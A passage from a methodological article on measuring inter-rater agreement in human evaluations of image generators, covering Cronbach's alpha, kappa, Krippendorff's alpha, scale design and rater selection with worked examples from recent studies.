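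| Scores combined | r = 0.17 | r = 0.30 | r = 0.57 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With 20 raters, a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80, which many researchers regard as good, requires an average correlation between raters of only 0.17. At that correlation, one rater's scores account for less than 3% of the variation in another's. With three raters, the average correlation has to be 0.57.

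Cronbach thought it odd to call a test more consistent just because it was longer: "A gallon of homogenized milk is no more homogeneous than a quart." If a researcher needs an index of consistency that doesn't depend on length, Cronbach recommended working backwards from alpha to the average correlation:

r = α ÷ (k − (k − 1)α)

For 20 raters, this gives 0.80 ÷ (20 − 19 × 0.80) = 0.17. Readers can do the same calculation for any paper that reports alpha and the number of raters.

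A high alpha from many weakly correlated raters is legitimate, because the average of 20 such people is fairly stable. Cronbach thought that a long test of weakly related questions could be highly satisfactory. But the 0.80 is the reliability of the average of all 20 raters and a poor guide to any one rater's. If a team takes it as proof of close agreement and has only one person rate each image in the next study, the scores will have a reliability of about 0.17.

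### Alpha across raters and alpha across criteria

When raters score each image on several criteria, such as fidelity, prompt alignment and aesthetic quality, researchers also use Cronbach's alpha to measure whether those scores rise and fall together. This is close to Cronbach's original purpose, with criteria in place of test questions.

Papers don't always specify whether they report Cronbach's alpha across criteria or Krippendorff's alpha across raters, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose one rater gives a picture of a lake 1 on all three criteria and a picture of a market 5 on all three, while another rater does the reverse. Cronbach's alpha is 1.00 because each rater gives a picture the same score on every criterion, but the interval form of Krippendorff's alpha is −0.5 because the raters disagree about both pictures. A high alpha across criteria is therefore no evidence that the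 raters agreed.

Whether a high alpha is desirable depends on the study's design. If four questions are all meant to measure fidelity, as in Likert's plan, a low alpha would suggest that one of them is badly worded or measures something else. If the criteria are meant to be separate, a high alpha may mean that raters formed one overall impression of each image and scored every criterion much the same. It may also mean that the better images were better in every respect, which is quite likely when a study mixes strong and weak generators.

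Researchers can't distinguish these two explanations from alpha alone, but they can by including images that are good on one criterion and bad on another, such as a flawless photograph with one cat fewer than the prompt asked for. If raters mark it down on both, they aren't judging the criteria separately, and the study has measured something closer to general approval three times.

A high alpha doesn't show that the combined scores measure one thing. Cronbach gave the example of a test with ten measures of physical size and ten vocabulary questions. If the correlations are 0.5 within each group and zero between groups, the average correlation is 0.24, and alpha for all 20 is 0.86. The total would still mean very little, since a tall person who knows few words could get the same score as a short person who knows many. Cronbach advised dividing such a test into its separate parts before using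 the formula.

### When one answer dominates

Kappa can be close to zero even when raters nearly always agree. Suppose two raters each judge whether 100 images from a model match their prompts, and they disagree about ten images, each saying "yes" to five that the other rejects. Here are three invented models:

| | Both say yes | Both say no | Raters disagree | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
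| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model E | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Model F | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Model G | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

Model G is so good that each rater says "yes" to 95% of its images. Two people answering "yes" at random at that rate would agree on 90.5% of the images, so the raters' 90% agreement is no better than chance.

Figures from *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) show the effect. The paper examined whether image generators favour particular cultural values when the prompt is neutral, such as a teacher talking with students. It checked its automatic judges against people on 60 images, each reviewed by three annotators. The better of its two automatic methods matched the human majority on 84.2% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.65, which implies a chance agreement of about 55%. If the method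 and the human majority had each given one particular answer 89% of the time, chance agreement would have been 80%, and the same 84.2% would have produced a kappa of 0.21.

Their other automatic method, which lists possible evidence from the scenario before anyone looks at the image, had a kappa of only 0.20 for one cultural dimension, the need for certainty. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to how rarely annotators found support for that dimension when they reviewed the method's list. The dominance of one answer is probably only part of the explanation, since people also found evidence in the pictures that the method had missed.

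Fleiss's kappa is especially likely to be low despite high agreement when raters answer yes-or-no questions that almost everything passes. *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives* (Pham, Russell and colleagues, 2025) had three annotators judge 30 generated stories, including whether each one fitted its writing prompt. An automatic judge had found that between 91% and 100% of such stories fitted their prompts, depending on the model. If each annotator had said "no" to one story, and each had chosen a different story, pairs of raters would have agreed 93% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa would have been −0.03.

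Some statisticians call this a paradox and prefer other coefficients. In kappa's defence, 90% agreement on Model G is weak evidence that the raters looked at the images, since two people who always clicked "yes" without looking would agree even more often. But the raters may have been careful and Model G may simply be excellent, in which case they get a low kappa only because the pictures are good. Both arguments are sound, because ratings that are nearly all the same contain little information about whether the raters can tell good images from bad. Including some images that clearly don't match their prompts would supply that information. Otherwise, a paper should report the raw agreement and the share of each answer beside kappa, so that readers can see whether nearly uniform ratings explain a low value.

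### When the items differ widely

The choice of items affects Krippendorff's alpha in a similar way. The images in the twelve ratings ranged from very poor to very good. If the team had tested only the two middle ones, the greenhouse and the chess game, the raters would have disagreed just as much, and Dₒ would still be 0.667. But the scores would run only from 2 to 4, so Dₑ would fall from 3.21 to 1.13 and alpha from 0.79 to 0.41.

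This is partly how a reliability coefficient should behave. A bathroom scale that is wrong by half a kilogram is good enough to tell adults from children but not to track a week's dieting. But alpha therefore describes the raters and the images together, and a value from one study doesn't carry over to another with a narrower or wider range of images.

Researchers can easily raise alpha, intentionally or not, by adding an old, obviously inferior generator to the comparison, because everyone agrees that its pictures are bad. The raters may be no better at distinguishing the two leading models, which is the comparison the paper is usually about. Calculating alpha separately for the images of each leading model avoids the problem.

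As generators improve and produce fewer plainly bad images, alpha will tend to fall even if raters are just as careful. Raters may partly offset this by spreading their scores over the whole scale, as Cooper and Yamagishi's listeners did when they heard only good speech.

### Weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation

Cohen introduced weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered scales, in 1968, according to *Beyond kappa*, a review of agreement measures (Banerjee et al., 1999). The researcher assigns a penalty to each size of disagreement, and the coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. The penalty is usually the absolute difference between the two scores (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights).

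Raters 1 and 2 in the table never give the same rating, so their unweighted kappa is negative (−0.23). Their weighted kappa is 0.33 with linear weights and 0.71 with quadratic weights. The choice of weights can double the result, so a paper that reports a weighted kappa without naming them leaves out important information.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. In the twelve ratings, the variance due to the images is 1.67, the variance due to the raters' different levels of generosity is 0.33, and there is nothing left over. Three versions are common:

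- For a single rater's score, the intraclass correlation is 1.67 ÷ (1.67 + 0.33) = 0.83.
- For the average of the three raters, generosity matters a third as much, so the value is 1.67 ÷ (1.67 + 0.11) = 0.94.
- If generosity doesn't count as error, because every rater scores every image, the value is 1.00. For an average of several raters, this version is the same as Cronbach's alpha.

*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath et al., 2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.80 for the average of three raters. Raters saw a picture of an object with an invented name beside an altered version of the picture, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the name still fitted. The value for a single rater is about 0.57 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The alterations ranged from slight to drastic, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than with pictures of similar quality.

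The coefficients are also related to one another. Banerjee et al. describe a version of kappa that is an intraclass correlation. *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper on software for calculating Krippendorff's alpha, reports that the interval form of alpha arises naturally from the kind of statistical model used for intraclass correlations. The coefficients differ mainly in whether they count near misses as partial agreement, whether they treat a rater's tendency to give higher scores as error, and whether they describe one rater or the average of several.

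### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word, usually taken from the scale in Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). According to the CBU statistics Wiki's *Benchmarks for kappa (Landis & Koch, 1977)*, a kappa of zero is "poor", and values above zero are "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" beyond that.

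Landis and Koch called these cut-offs clearly arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. The cut-offs are spaced evenly, 0.20 apart, for convenience and were not derived from data or from the consequences of disagreement.

The labels also depend on how many answers the raters could choose from. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, explains that merging neighbouring categories on an ordered scale tends to raise kappa, since most disagreements are between neighbours. On the twelve ratings, Fleiss's kappa is 0.14 ("slight") with all five scores. It rises to 0.49 ("moderate") when the scores are merged into three groups (1–2, 3 and 4–5), and to 0.66 ("substantial") with two groups (1–2 and 3–5).

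Applying the labels to other coefficients is even riskier. On the twelve ratings, Fleiss's kappa was only "slight", but Krippendorff's interval alpha would be "substantial" and Cronbach's alpha "almost perfect". Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey for researchers who label text, that weighted, alpha-like coefficients may suit many labelling tasks better than kappa, but that their values are even harder to interpret.

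A useful threshold would depend on what the team does with the scores. An alpha of 0.4 may be enough to compare two models' average scores over a thousand images each, because averaging cancels out much of the raters' noise. Deciding whether to delete one particular image may require an alpha above 0.8.

### Disagreement as information

All of these coefficients treat differences between raters as error. That is reasonable when a question has a right answer, such as how many cats are in an image, but less so for aesthetic quality, where two careful people may like different things.

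Suppose six people rate four images for beauty. Three of them like soft, painterly pictures and three like sharp ones.

| Image | Each of the painterly group | Each of the sharp group | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misty harbour | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Soft portrait | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Street at noon | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Circuit board | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |

Krippendorff's interval alpha is 1.00 within each group but −0.15 for the six raters together, which looks like a failed study. The mean opinion scores make the four images look equally mediocre, though each would please half the audience more than the other half. Recruiting more people from the same two groups, or training the raters until they agreed, would not help. Training could make the results worse by teaching half the raters to report preferences they don't hold.

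Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GENFIG1*, suggest that taste explains some of the disagreement in their own study. Nine researchers ranked six versions of the opening figure for each of 106 scientific papers, with two or three people ranking each set. Their rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.50, which Guan and colleagues call moderate agreement. Tau is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties, 0.50 means that they agree on three pairs out of four. One of the six versions, the paper's original figure, was usually much better than the rest, and two were usually much worse. Experts might be expected to agree more closely when the figures differ this much.

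Guan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a mix of technical judgment and personal preference, as some people care more about visual design and others about how much information the figure contains. This is plausible, but careless rating could have produced the same tau.

Researchers can tell careless raters from those with unusual taste by showing them some images twice, because only the careless ones will contradict their earlier scores. If raters seem to fall into distinct groups, researchers should identify the groups from half of the images and check that they still differ on the other half, because some grouping will always appear by chance. Groups defined by something known in advance, such as age, country or professional training, are more convincing.

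Many studies settle disagreements by majority vote, which discards this information. Lyu and colleagues' three annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 when they reviewed the evidence found in each image, and the study used the answer that at least two of them gave as the human label. When the question is which cultural values a picture expresses, the outvoted annotator may have seen something that many viewers would also see.

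The mean opinion score is still useful when raters' tastes differ. With an average correlation of 0.17 between raters, the average of 20 people's ratings is a fairly reliable measure of what people like on the whole, though it predicts any one person's opinion badly. That is enough for a company choosing one default style for all its customers, but a company that can offer each customer a different style would learn more from the individual ratings.

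## Experiments on questions, scales and prompts

Low agreement can mean that the raters were careless or that the question was unclear. To find out how much the question matters, researchers can keep the images and the type of rater the same and change only what they ask.

### Vague and specific wording

Otani and colleagues did this with 200 pictures and their captions. Half were real photographs, and Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, made the other half from captions. Three crowdsourced raters scored each picture for fidelity and prompt alignment, and no rater could score more than 40 pictures.

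One version of the form had the general labels common on five-point scales, and its fidelity question asked about the picture's overall quality. The other asked whether the picture looked AI-generated or real, and its alignment labels were more specific, such as "Has a few minor discrepancies". Otani and colleagues used the specific version in their main study, where the instructions explained when to choose that label. For example, it applied if the caption put a cat on top of a computer keyboard and the picture showed both, but with the cat somewhere else. Raters also had to ignore irregular shapes and textures when they judged alignment, because those count against fidelity.

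Krippendorff's alpha rose on both criteria:

| | Vague version | Specific version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Prompt alignment | 0.07 | 0.26 |

These gains greatly reduce the number of raters needed. If alpha is roughly the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that it would take about nine raters with the vague fidelity question to match the average of three raters with the specific one. For alignment, it would take 14.

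The specific version of the fidelity scale changed both the question and the labels, so the result mixes their effects. "Is this a good picture?" is partly a matter of taste, but "Is this picture real?" has a right answer, and half of the pictures were real. A dull snapshot might get a 3 for quality from one rater and a 4 from another, but a 5 for realism from both. The alignment comparison is cleaner because both versions were about the match with the caption.

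Even with specific labels, the alpha for alignment was low, at 0.26, partly because the ratings were bunched at the top of the scale. Stable Diffusion's pictures averaged 4.18 for alignment and the real photographs 4.76, so there were few differences for raters to agree on. For fidelity, the averages were 2.83 and 4.43.

### One score, marked words or a list of questions

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, compared whole annotation templates. Their 40 raters gave about 108,000 judgments of prompt alignment in 2,675 hours, about a minute and a half each. The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, its successor SDXL, and Google's Muse and Imagen.

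In three of the four templates, raters judged one image at a time:

- **Scale.** The rater answers "How consistent is the image with the prompt?" from 1 (inconsistent) to 5 (consistent), or chooses "Unsure".
- **Word marking.** The rater marks every word of the prompt as aligned, not aligned or unsure, and the researchers combine the marks into one score.
- **Question list.** Software turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions. If the prompt asks for a cartoon cat in a professor's outfit writing a book with a certain title, the questions are whether there is a cat, whether it is a cartoon, whether it wears the outfit, whether it is writing a book and whether the title is right.

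In the fourth template, raters chose the better of two images.

Half of the 2,000 prompts came from existing collections. A language model helped to write most of the others, each of which tests a particular skill, such as counting, colour or negation. Krippendorff's alpha for each generator was:

| | Existing prompts: words | Existing prompts: scale | Existing prompts: questions | New prompts: words | New prompts: scale | New prompts: questions |
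| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Muse | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| SDXL | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Wiles and colleagues conclude that the two detailed templates are more reliable than the scale. This holds for every generator on the new prompts. On the existing prompts, the scale was more reliable than the question list for Muse and SDXL, and its average is lower only because of the 0.36 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Without that generator, the scale would average 0.73 and the question list 0.66. Wiles and colleagues suspect that the 0.36 is due to the poorer quality of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images.

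We might expect better agreement from the detailed templates partly because they collect more information. A rater who marks twelve words makes twelve small judgments, so a slip on one has little effect on the total, just as a badly worded statement has little effect on Likert's sum. The extra work took about 30 seconds per image. Corneanu, Feng and Martinez (2025), in *Structured Human Assessment of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, also got higher agreement than their baseline method by guiding raters through a series of questions.

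Some of the agreement in word marking may be between raters who answered "Unsure", since the alphas include those answers, according to the 2024 preprint of the Gecko paper. On the existing prompts, "Unsure" made up more than 40% of the word-marking ratings for Imagen and Muse, 20% for SDXL and 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Word-marking agreement was also highest for Imagen and Muse and lowest for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

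The choice of template could also change which generator was rated better. On the existing prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored higher than Imagen with the scale and the word marks, but lower with the question list. All three differences were statistically significant at p < 0.001.

At least some of the conflict comes from bad questions, which measuring agreement between raters cannot detect. For the prompt "A bridge with no cars on it", the software asked whether there were cars. Word marking gave all four generators' images full marks, but the question list gave three of them only 0.5 out of 1. Careful raters will all give the same answer to such a question, which raises alpha but lowers the score of a correct image.

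### Reliable prompts

Wiles and colleagues noticed that some prompts divide raters whatever the template. Judging "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf" requires knowing what that Scottish soft drink looks like, and people can reasonably differ about what makes a sculpture "futuristic". To find the prompts without this problem, they followed three steps:

1. For each combination of generator and template, they measured how much the ratings of each prompt varied between raters, and kept the prompts with less than half of the largest variation found.
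2. They kept only the prompts that passed for all four generators and all three single-image templates.
3. They dropped any prompt for which every rating on the scale was "Unsure".

This left 531 of the 1,000 existing prompts and 725 of the 1,000 new ones. Reporting high agreement on prompts chosen for high agreement would be circular, so Wiles and colleagues tested the selection on the side-by-side template, which they had not used to choose the prompts. Average alpha on that template rose only from 0.45 to 0.47 for the existing prompts and from 0.49 to 0.54 for the new ones.

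On the reliable new prompts, all templates ranked the generators the same way. On the reliable existing prompts, the contradiction between Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained, so unclear prompts can't have been its only cause.

Keeping only the prompts on which raters agree also makes the test easier. The existing prompts with the most agreement averaged 54 characters, and those with the least averaged 173. A typical high-agreement prompt is "a black cat sitting in a field of grass", while a typical low-agreement one is a paragraph about a snowboarder, his clothes, a rock and a pine tree. A team that keeps only reliable prompts will get less noisy rankings, but the rankings may not apply to people who write long prompts. Good generators are also most likely to differ from mediocre ones on long prompts.

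### Matching the method to the skill

Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* that no single annotation template suits every skill. For each skill, three recent generators made images from 30 prompts. The same six professional raters, all with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, judged the images with more than one method.

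| What the raters judged | Method | Alpha | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual artifacts | 1-to-5 scale | 0.39 | 0.27–0.50 |
| Visual artifacts | Painting the faulty regions | 0.82 | 0.56–0.89 |
| Rendered text | Yes or no | 0.63 | 0.47–0.75 |
| Rendered text | 1-to-5 scale | 0.81 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Rendered text | Word by word | 0.89 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Landmarks, styles and named things | Yes or no | 0.47 | 0.25–0.68 |
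| Landmarks, styles and named things | Yes or no, with reference pictures | 0.57 | 0.47–0.66 |
| Landmarks, styles and named things | Similarity scale, with reference pictures | 0.64 | 0.54–0.72 |

For text inside the image, the yes-or-no question was whether the text was correct. This treats a sign with one wrong letter the same as a sign full of gibberish, and raters have to decide for themselves how strict to be. In the word-by-word method, raters mark each expected word as correct or incorrect and mark any gap between words where extra text appears. The score is the number of correct words minus the number of marked gaps, divided by the number of expected words, with a minimum of zero. If a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" and the image has "OPEN OPEN 24 HOUR", two words are correct and one gap is marked, so the score is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33.

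Word-by-word marking had the highest alpha, but its interval overlaps with the scale's. With only 90 images, the evidence that both methods improve on yes-or-no answers is stronger than the evidence that word-by-word marking improves on the scale.

For landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, the main problem was that raters didn't know what the subject should look like, and they answered "Unsure" 63% of the time. Showing three reference pictures beside the generated image cut that to 2.5%. This is the clearest result in the study, and it probably applies to many other prompts, including the bottle of Irn-Bru. Agreement rose less, and the intervals for the three methods overlap. Software retrieves the reference pictures automatically, so a wrong picture would mislead all six raters in the same way.

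Eldesokey and colleagues also tested how many raters each method needed for a stable alpha. They calculated alpha for random groups of two or more of the six raters and looked at how much it depended on who was in the group. Painting and both methods with reference pictures became stable with four raters. The 1-to-5 scale for artifacts and the yes-or-no question without references were still unstable with all six. Alpha for word-by-word marking varied little at any group size.

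They then used the best method for each skill to compare four generators on 43 prompts. Scores from any four of the raters had an average rank correlation above 0.8 with the full panel's scores for every skill. That is less impressive with only four generators, because swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of exactly 0.8. The four raters were also part of the panel they were compared with, so the result doesn't show how six new people would have scored the generators.

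### Whether a painted area measures quality

Alpha for visual artifacts rose from 0.39 to 0.82, the largest rise in the study, but the two methods may not measure the same thing. Raters using the scale judged how realistic and free of artifacts the image looked. When they painted, their score was the share of pixels they marked as faulty. A misplaced eye can ruin a portrait while covering very few pixels, and slightly smeared grass may cover much of a landscape that still looks fine.

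Some evidence suggests that area does carry information about quality. *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks* (2023) describes software that finds faulty regions and divides their area by the area of the image. The paper reports that, across thousands of generated faces, quality gradually fell as this ratio rose, and that the ratio ranked images by quality better than two leading automatic methods. In *Semi-Truths* (2024), people judged whether an edited image had changed "not much", "some" or "a lot", and the area of the edit matched their answers better than other measures did. But a large change is not necessarily a bad one, and people could not see some edits that changed many pixels.

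The painted area works less well as a measure when images are good. In the comparison of four generators, the artifact scores were 0.998, 0.997, 0.996 and 0.995, which implies that raters painted between 0.2% and 0.5% of the average image. Eldesokey and colleagues take this as a sign that recent generators have largely closed the gap in avoiding artifacts. The scores may equally mean that area is too coarse a measure. In a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, 0.4% is a patch about 65 pixels on each side, enough to cover a badly drawn eye.

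The same problem undermines another result. Eldesokey and colleagues counted an "extreme disagreement" when two raters' scores for an image differed by at least 40% of the scoring range. This happened for 62% of images on the 1-to-5 scale and for none when raters painted. A two-point gap is enough on the 1-to-5 scale, but when painting, the areas two raters marked would have to differ by at least 40% of the image, which is almost impossible when most faults are small. The lack of extreme disagreements is therefore weak evidence that the raters agreed.

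Alpha can also be misleading because a few badly damaged images can dominate it. Suppose two raters paint ten images. In nine of them, one rater paints 1% of the image and the other paints nothing, and they take turns seeing a fault. In the tenth, they paint 30% and 28%. The interval form of Krippendorff's alpha is 0.99 for all ten images but −0.89 for the first nine, where the raters never agreed that there was a fault. The actual data may be nothing like this, but the interval of 0.56 to 0.89 is wide, as it would be if the result depended heavily on a few images.

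Painting also doesn't fully capture missing objects or parts, such as a horse's fourth leg, as Eldesokey and colleagues acknowledge of their own design. The size of the painted area doesn't show how serious a fault is, either. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026), annotators outlined 18,202 faults and sorted them into seven types, which would let researchers give more weight to a deformed hand than to a patch of blur.

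The objection is partly right. Painting is a good way to locate faults, and raters probably do agree better about where the faults are than about an overall score. But the higher alpha doesn't show that painted area is a better measure of quality. The same six people scored and painted the same images, so correlating the two sets of results would test this directly. Until that is done, a team that cares about how good its images look should also ask for a score.

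### "Real or fake?"

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) replaced the rating scale with a question that has a right answer. Each rater sees a set of images, half of them real photographs and half from one generator, and decides whether each one is real or fake. HYPE has timed and untimed versions.

The timed version uses a staircase procedure, a method from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive things:

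1. After a countdown, an image appears for half a second.
2. Four distorted images flash up for 30 milliseconds each, so that the rater can't go on examining an afterimage.
3. The rater answers "real" or "fake" and finds out at once whether that was correct.
4. After a correct answer, the next image appears for less time. After a mistake, it appears for longer. The time always stays between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds.

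The staircase is meant to find the shortest exposure time at which a rater is right 75% of the time. It settles at that time only if the step up is three times the step down, so that one mistake cancels three correct answers. Zhou and colleagues give the steps as 10 and 30 milliseconds, but describe the larger one as the step down. That would make the staircase settle at 25% correct, so it is probably an error in the text. Each rater completes three blocks of 150 images, and the researchers average the most common exposure time from each block. A longer time means a better generator, because people need longer to spot its fakes.

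In the untimed version, each rater judges 50 real and 50 fake images, and the score is the percentage of mistakes. A score of 50% means that people cannot tell the generator's images from photographs. This version took each rater ten minutes instead of an hour, and testing one generator with 30 raters cost about $60 instead of $360.

Zhou and colleagues tested four generators that produced images of faces at 64 by 64 pixels. All four were generative adversarial networks, the leading type of image generator at the time.

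| Generator | Timed version | Untimed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN | 439 ms | 50.7% |
| ProGAN | 364 ms | 40.3% |
| BEGAN | about 100 ms | 10.0% |
| WGAN-GP | about 100 ms | 3.8% |

The timed and untimed versions give the same order, but only the untimed one separates BEGAN from WGAN-GP, because both had reached the minimum time in the timed one. To estimate the uncertainty, Zhou and colleagues used a bootstrap with 10,000 samples, each made by drawing 30 raters at random from the original 30, with repeats allowed. The 95% interval for StyleGAN's untimed score was 48.2% to 53.1%.

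The score counts mistakes on real photographs as well as on fakes because some people are quicker to say "real" than others. Raters judged 62.2% of StyleGAN's faces and 60.7% of the real photographs to be real, so the first figure partly reflects how readily they said "real".

Because researchers know which images are real, they can also check the raters. To take part, people had to classify at least 65% of both the real and the fake images correctly in a trial, and they earned two cents for each correct answer. These precautions matter more here than in an ordinary rating study, because people who click at random will be wrong half of the time, which makes the generator look perfect.

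HYPE scores depend heavily on the photographs and the size of the images. When Zhou and colleagues tested StyleGAN on a collection of faces 1,024 pixels square, its untimed score was only 27.6%, perhaps because faults are easier to see in larger images. HYPE also fails to distinguish generators at either end of its range. All three generators tested on images of baseball players scored between 1.9% and 2.8%, with no reliable difference between them. Two generators that both reach 50% will look equal even if one makes much more attractive images. HYPE measures only realism, not prompt alignment.

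The specific fidelity question that Otani and colleagues used is a graded form of the same question, and so is the one in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), where raters scored from 0 to 100 how much each face looked AI-made. The researchers classified a face as AI-looking only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its average score was above 60. This rule is cautious, but it makes the result depend on the number of raters. If scores for a face average 65 with a standard deviation of 20, the face counts as AI-looking with 100 raters but not with ten.

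### The number of options and the middle option

There is little recent evidence on how many options a scale should have. The rendered-text experiment by Eldesokey and colleagues in effect compared two options with five, and five did better. That makes sense when failures vary in severity, as they do with misspelled signs.

The best recent test of longer scales used text instead of images. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score 150 items, ranging from pairs of sentences to chatbot answers, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students' average scores were highly reliable on every scale. The choice of scale mattered more for automatic judges, which matched the human scores best on 0–5 and worst on 0–10.

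This doesn't prove that scale length makes no difference to people. Raters could use fractions, so someone who wanted to distinguish 3.4 from 3.5 could do so on the shortest scale, and the test changed only the range of numbers. The average of 12 people can also be reliable even when single raters are not. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging 12 ratings raises a single-rater reliability of 0.6 to 0.95, and one of 0.8 to only slightly more, 0.98.

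The middle option can be ambiguous. On a scale from "AI-generated" to "real", one rater may choose 3 for a convincing image with an obvious flaw, and another may choose 3 because they have no idea. A separate "Unsure" option, like the one in Gecko, distinguishes these answers. Without it, the 63% of "Unsure" answers about landmarks and styles could have ended up in the average as guesses.

On some scales, the middle option is the best answer. In *GenScale* (2026), a benchmark of whether generators draw objects at the right size relative to each other, raters use five options that run from too small through proportionate to too large. Averaging these answers would hide errors, because a generator that draws half of its mice too large and half too small would get a mean score of "proportionate". The same can happen with one image if raters disagree. *GenScale* therefore takes the most common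 answer for each item and uses the median to break ties. The median can hide errors too. If four of the nine raters say "slightly too small", four say "slightly too large" and one says "proportionate", the median is "proportionate". Scoring each answer by its distance from the middle would avoid the problem.

### The same question with different prompts

Agreement also varies with the prompts, even when the question stays the same. After their wording experiment, Otani and colleagues used the specific version of the question with three sets of prompts. COCO Captions contains descriptions of everyday photographs, while PartiPrompts and DrawBench were written to test image generators.

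| Prompt set | Prompts | Alpha for fidelity | Alpha for prompt alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO Captions | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| PartiPrompts | 1,337 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| DrawBench | 200 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Otani and colleagues suggest that DrawBench is harder to judge because its prompts include long texts, rare words and misspellings, and generators often fail badly on them. It is hard to judge how well an image matches a prompt when both are confusing.

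That can't be the whole explanation for the high figures on COCO, because only that set included real photographs, and a wider range of quality raises alpha even if raters agree no better about the generated images. The photographs' average fidelity score was 4.49, while the four generators' averages ranged from 1.77 to 3.09. The variance between the sources' average scores is 0.89 with the photographs and 0.24 without them, compared with about 0.17 on the other two prompt sets.

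The comparison between PartiPrompts and DrawBench is fairer, since neither included photographs and the same four generators made the images. The generators' average alignment scores were also about equally spread out on the two sets. Yet alpha for alignment was 0.40 on PartiPrompts and 0.19 on DrawBench, which supports the idea that the prompts affect agreement. However, different people rated the two sets, 181 for PartiPrompts and only 40 for DrawBench.

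The choice of generators can have an equally large effect. In *LogiStory* (2026), a study of images that illustrate stories, 30 people rated the output of eight methods, and alpha for aesthetic appeal was 0.60. The researchers attributed this to similar images from some of the methods and recalculated alpha for four that they considered representative. It rose to 0.86, and the alphas for the other three criteria also rose. They present this as confirmation that the ratings are reliable, but the raters were the same, and alpha rose because the remaining methods were easier to tell apart.

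For the same reason, alphas from different studies are a poor guide to which question is better. Gecko defines only the two ends of its scale, a practice that Otani and colleagues criticise, and its alphas for alignment were mostly between 0.56 and 0.78. Otani and colleagues labelled every option and got alphas between 0.19 and 0.48. The two studies used different prompts, generators and raters, so this difference doesn't show that raters agree more without labels.

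## Experiments on who rates and how many ratings are needed

Otani and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they changed only the raters. The pictures were again 100 real photographs and 100 images from Stable Diffusion, and the form was the specific version. They posted the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk four times on the same day, each time for a different group of workers, and three workers scored each picture.

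All the workers had to be adults who accepted that they might see offensive content. The four groups combined these further filters:

- Experience: the worker had completed more than 5,000 tasks, and clients had approved at least 99% of them.
- Location: the worker was in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia or New Zealand.
- Test: the worker gave English as a first language and answered two simple questions correctly, to show that they could judge image quality and match a picture to a text.
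- Masters: the worker held a status that Amazon gave to people it considered good performers.

| Filters | Alpha for fidelity | Alpha for alignment | Median seconds per task | Fidelity of Stable Diffusion images | Fidelity of photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experience | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experience, location | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Experience, location, test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
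| Masters | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

Stable Diffusion's fidelity score fell from 3.81 with the loosest filter to 2.65 with the strictest. That 1.16-point drop is more than twice the 0.53-point gap between the best and second-best generators in the main study.

The Masters' scores are also the most believable, because the real photographs provide a check on the ratings. The Masters rated the photographs 1.93 points higher than the generated images, while the group with only the experience filter rated them 0.97 points higher. That group also worked the fastest, and raters who see little difference between a photograph and a 2022 image generator's output are probably not looking closely.

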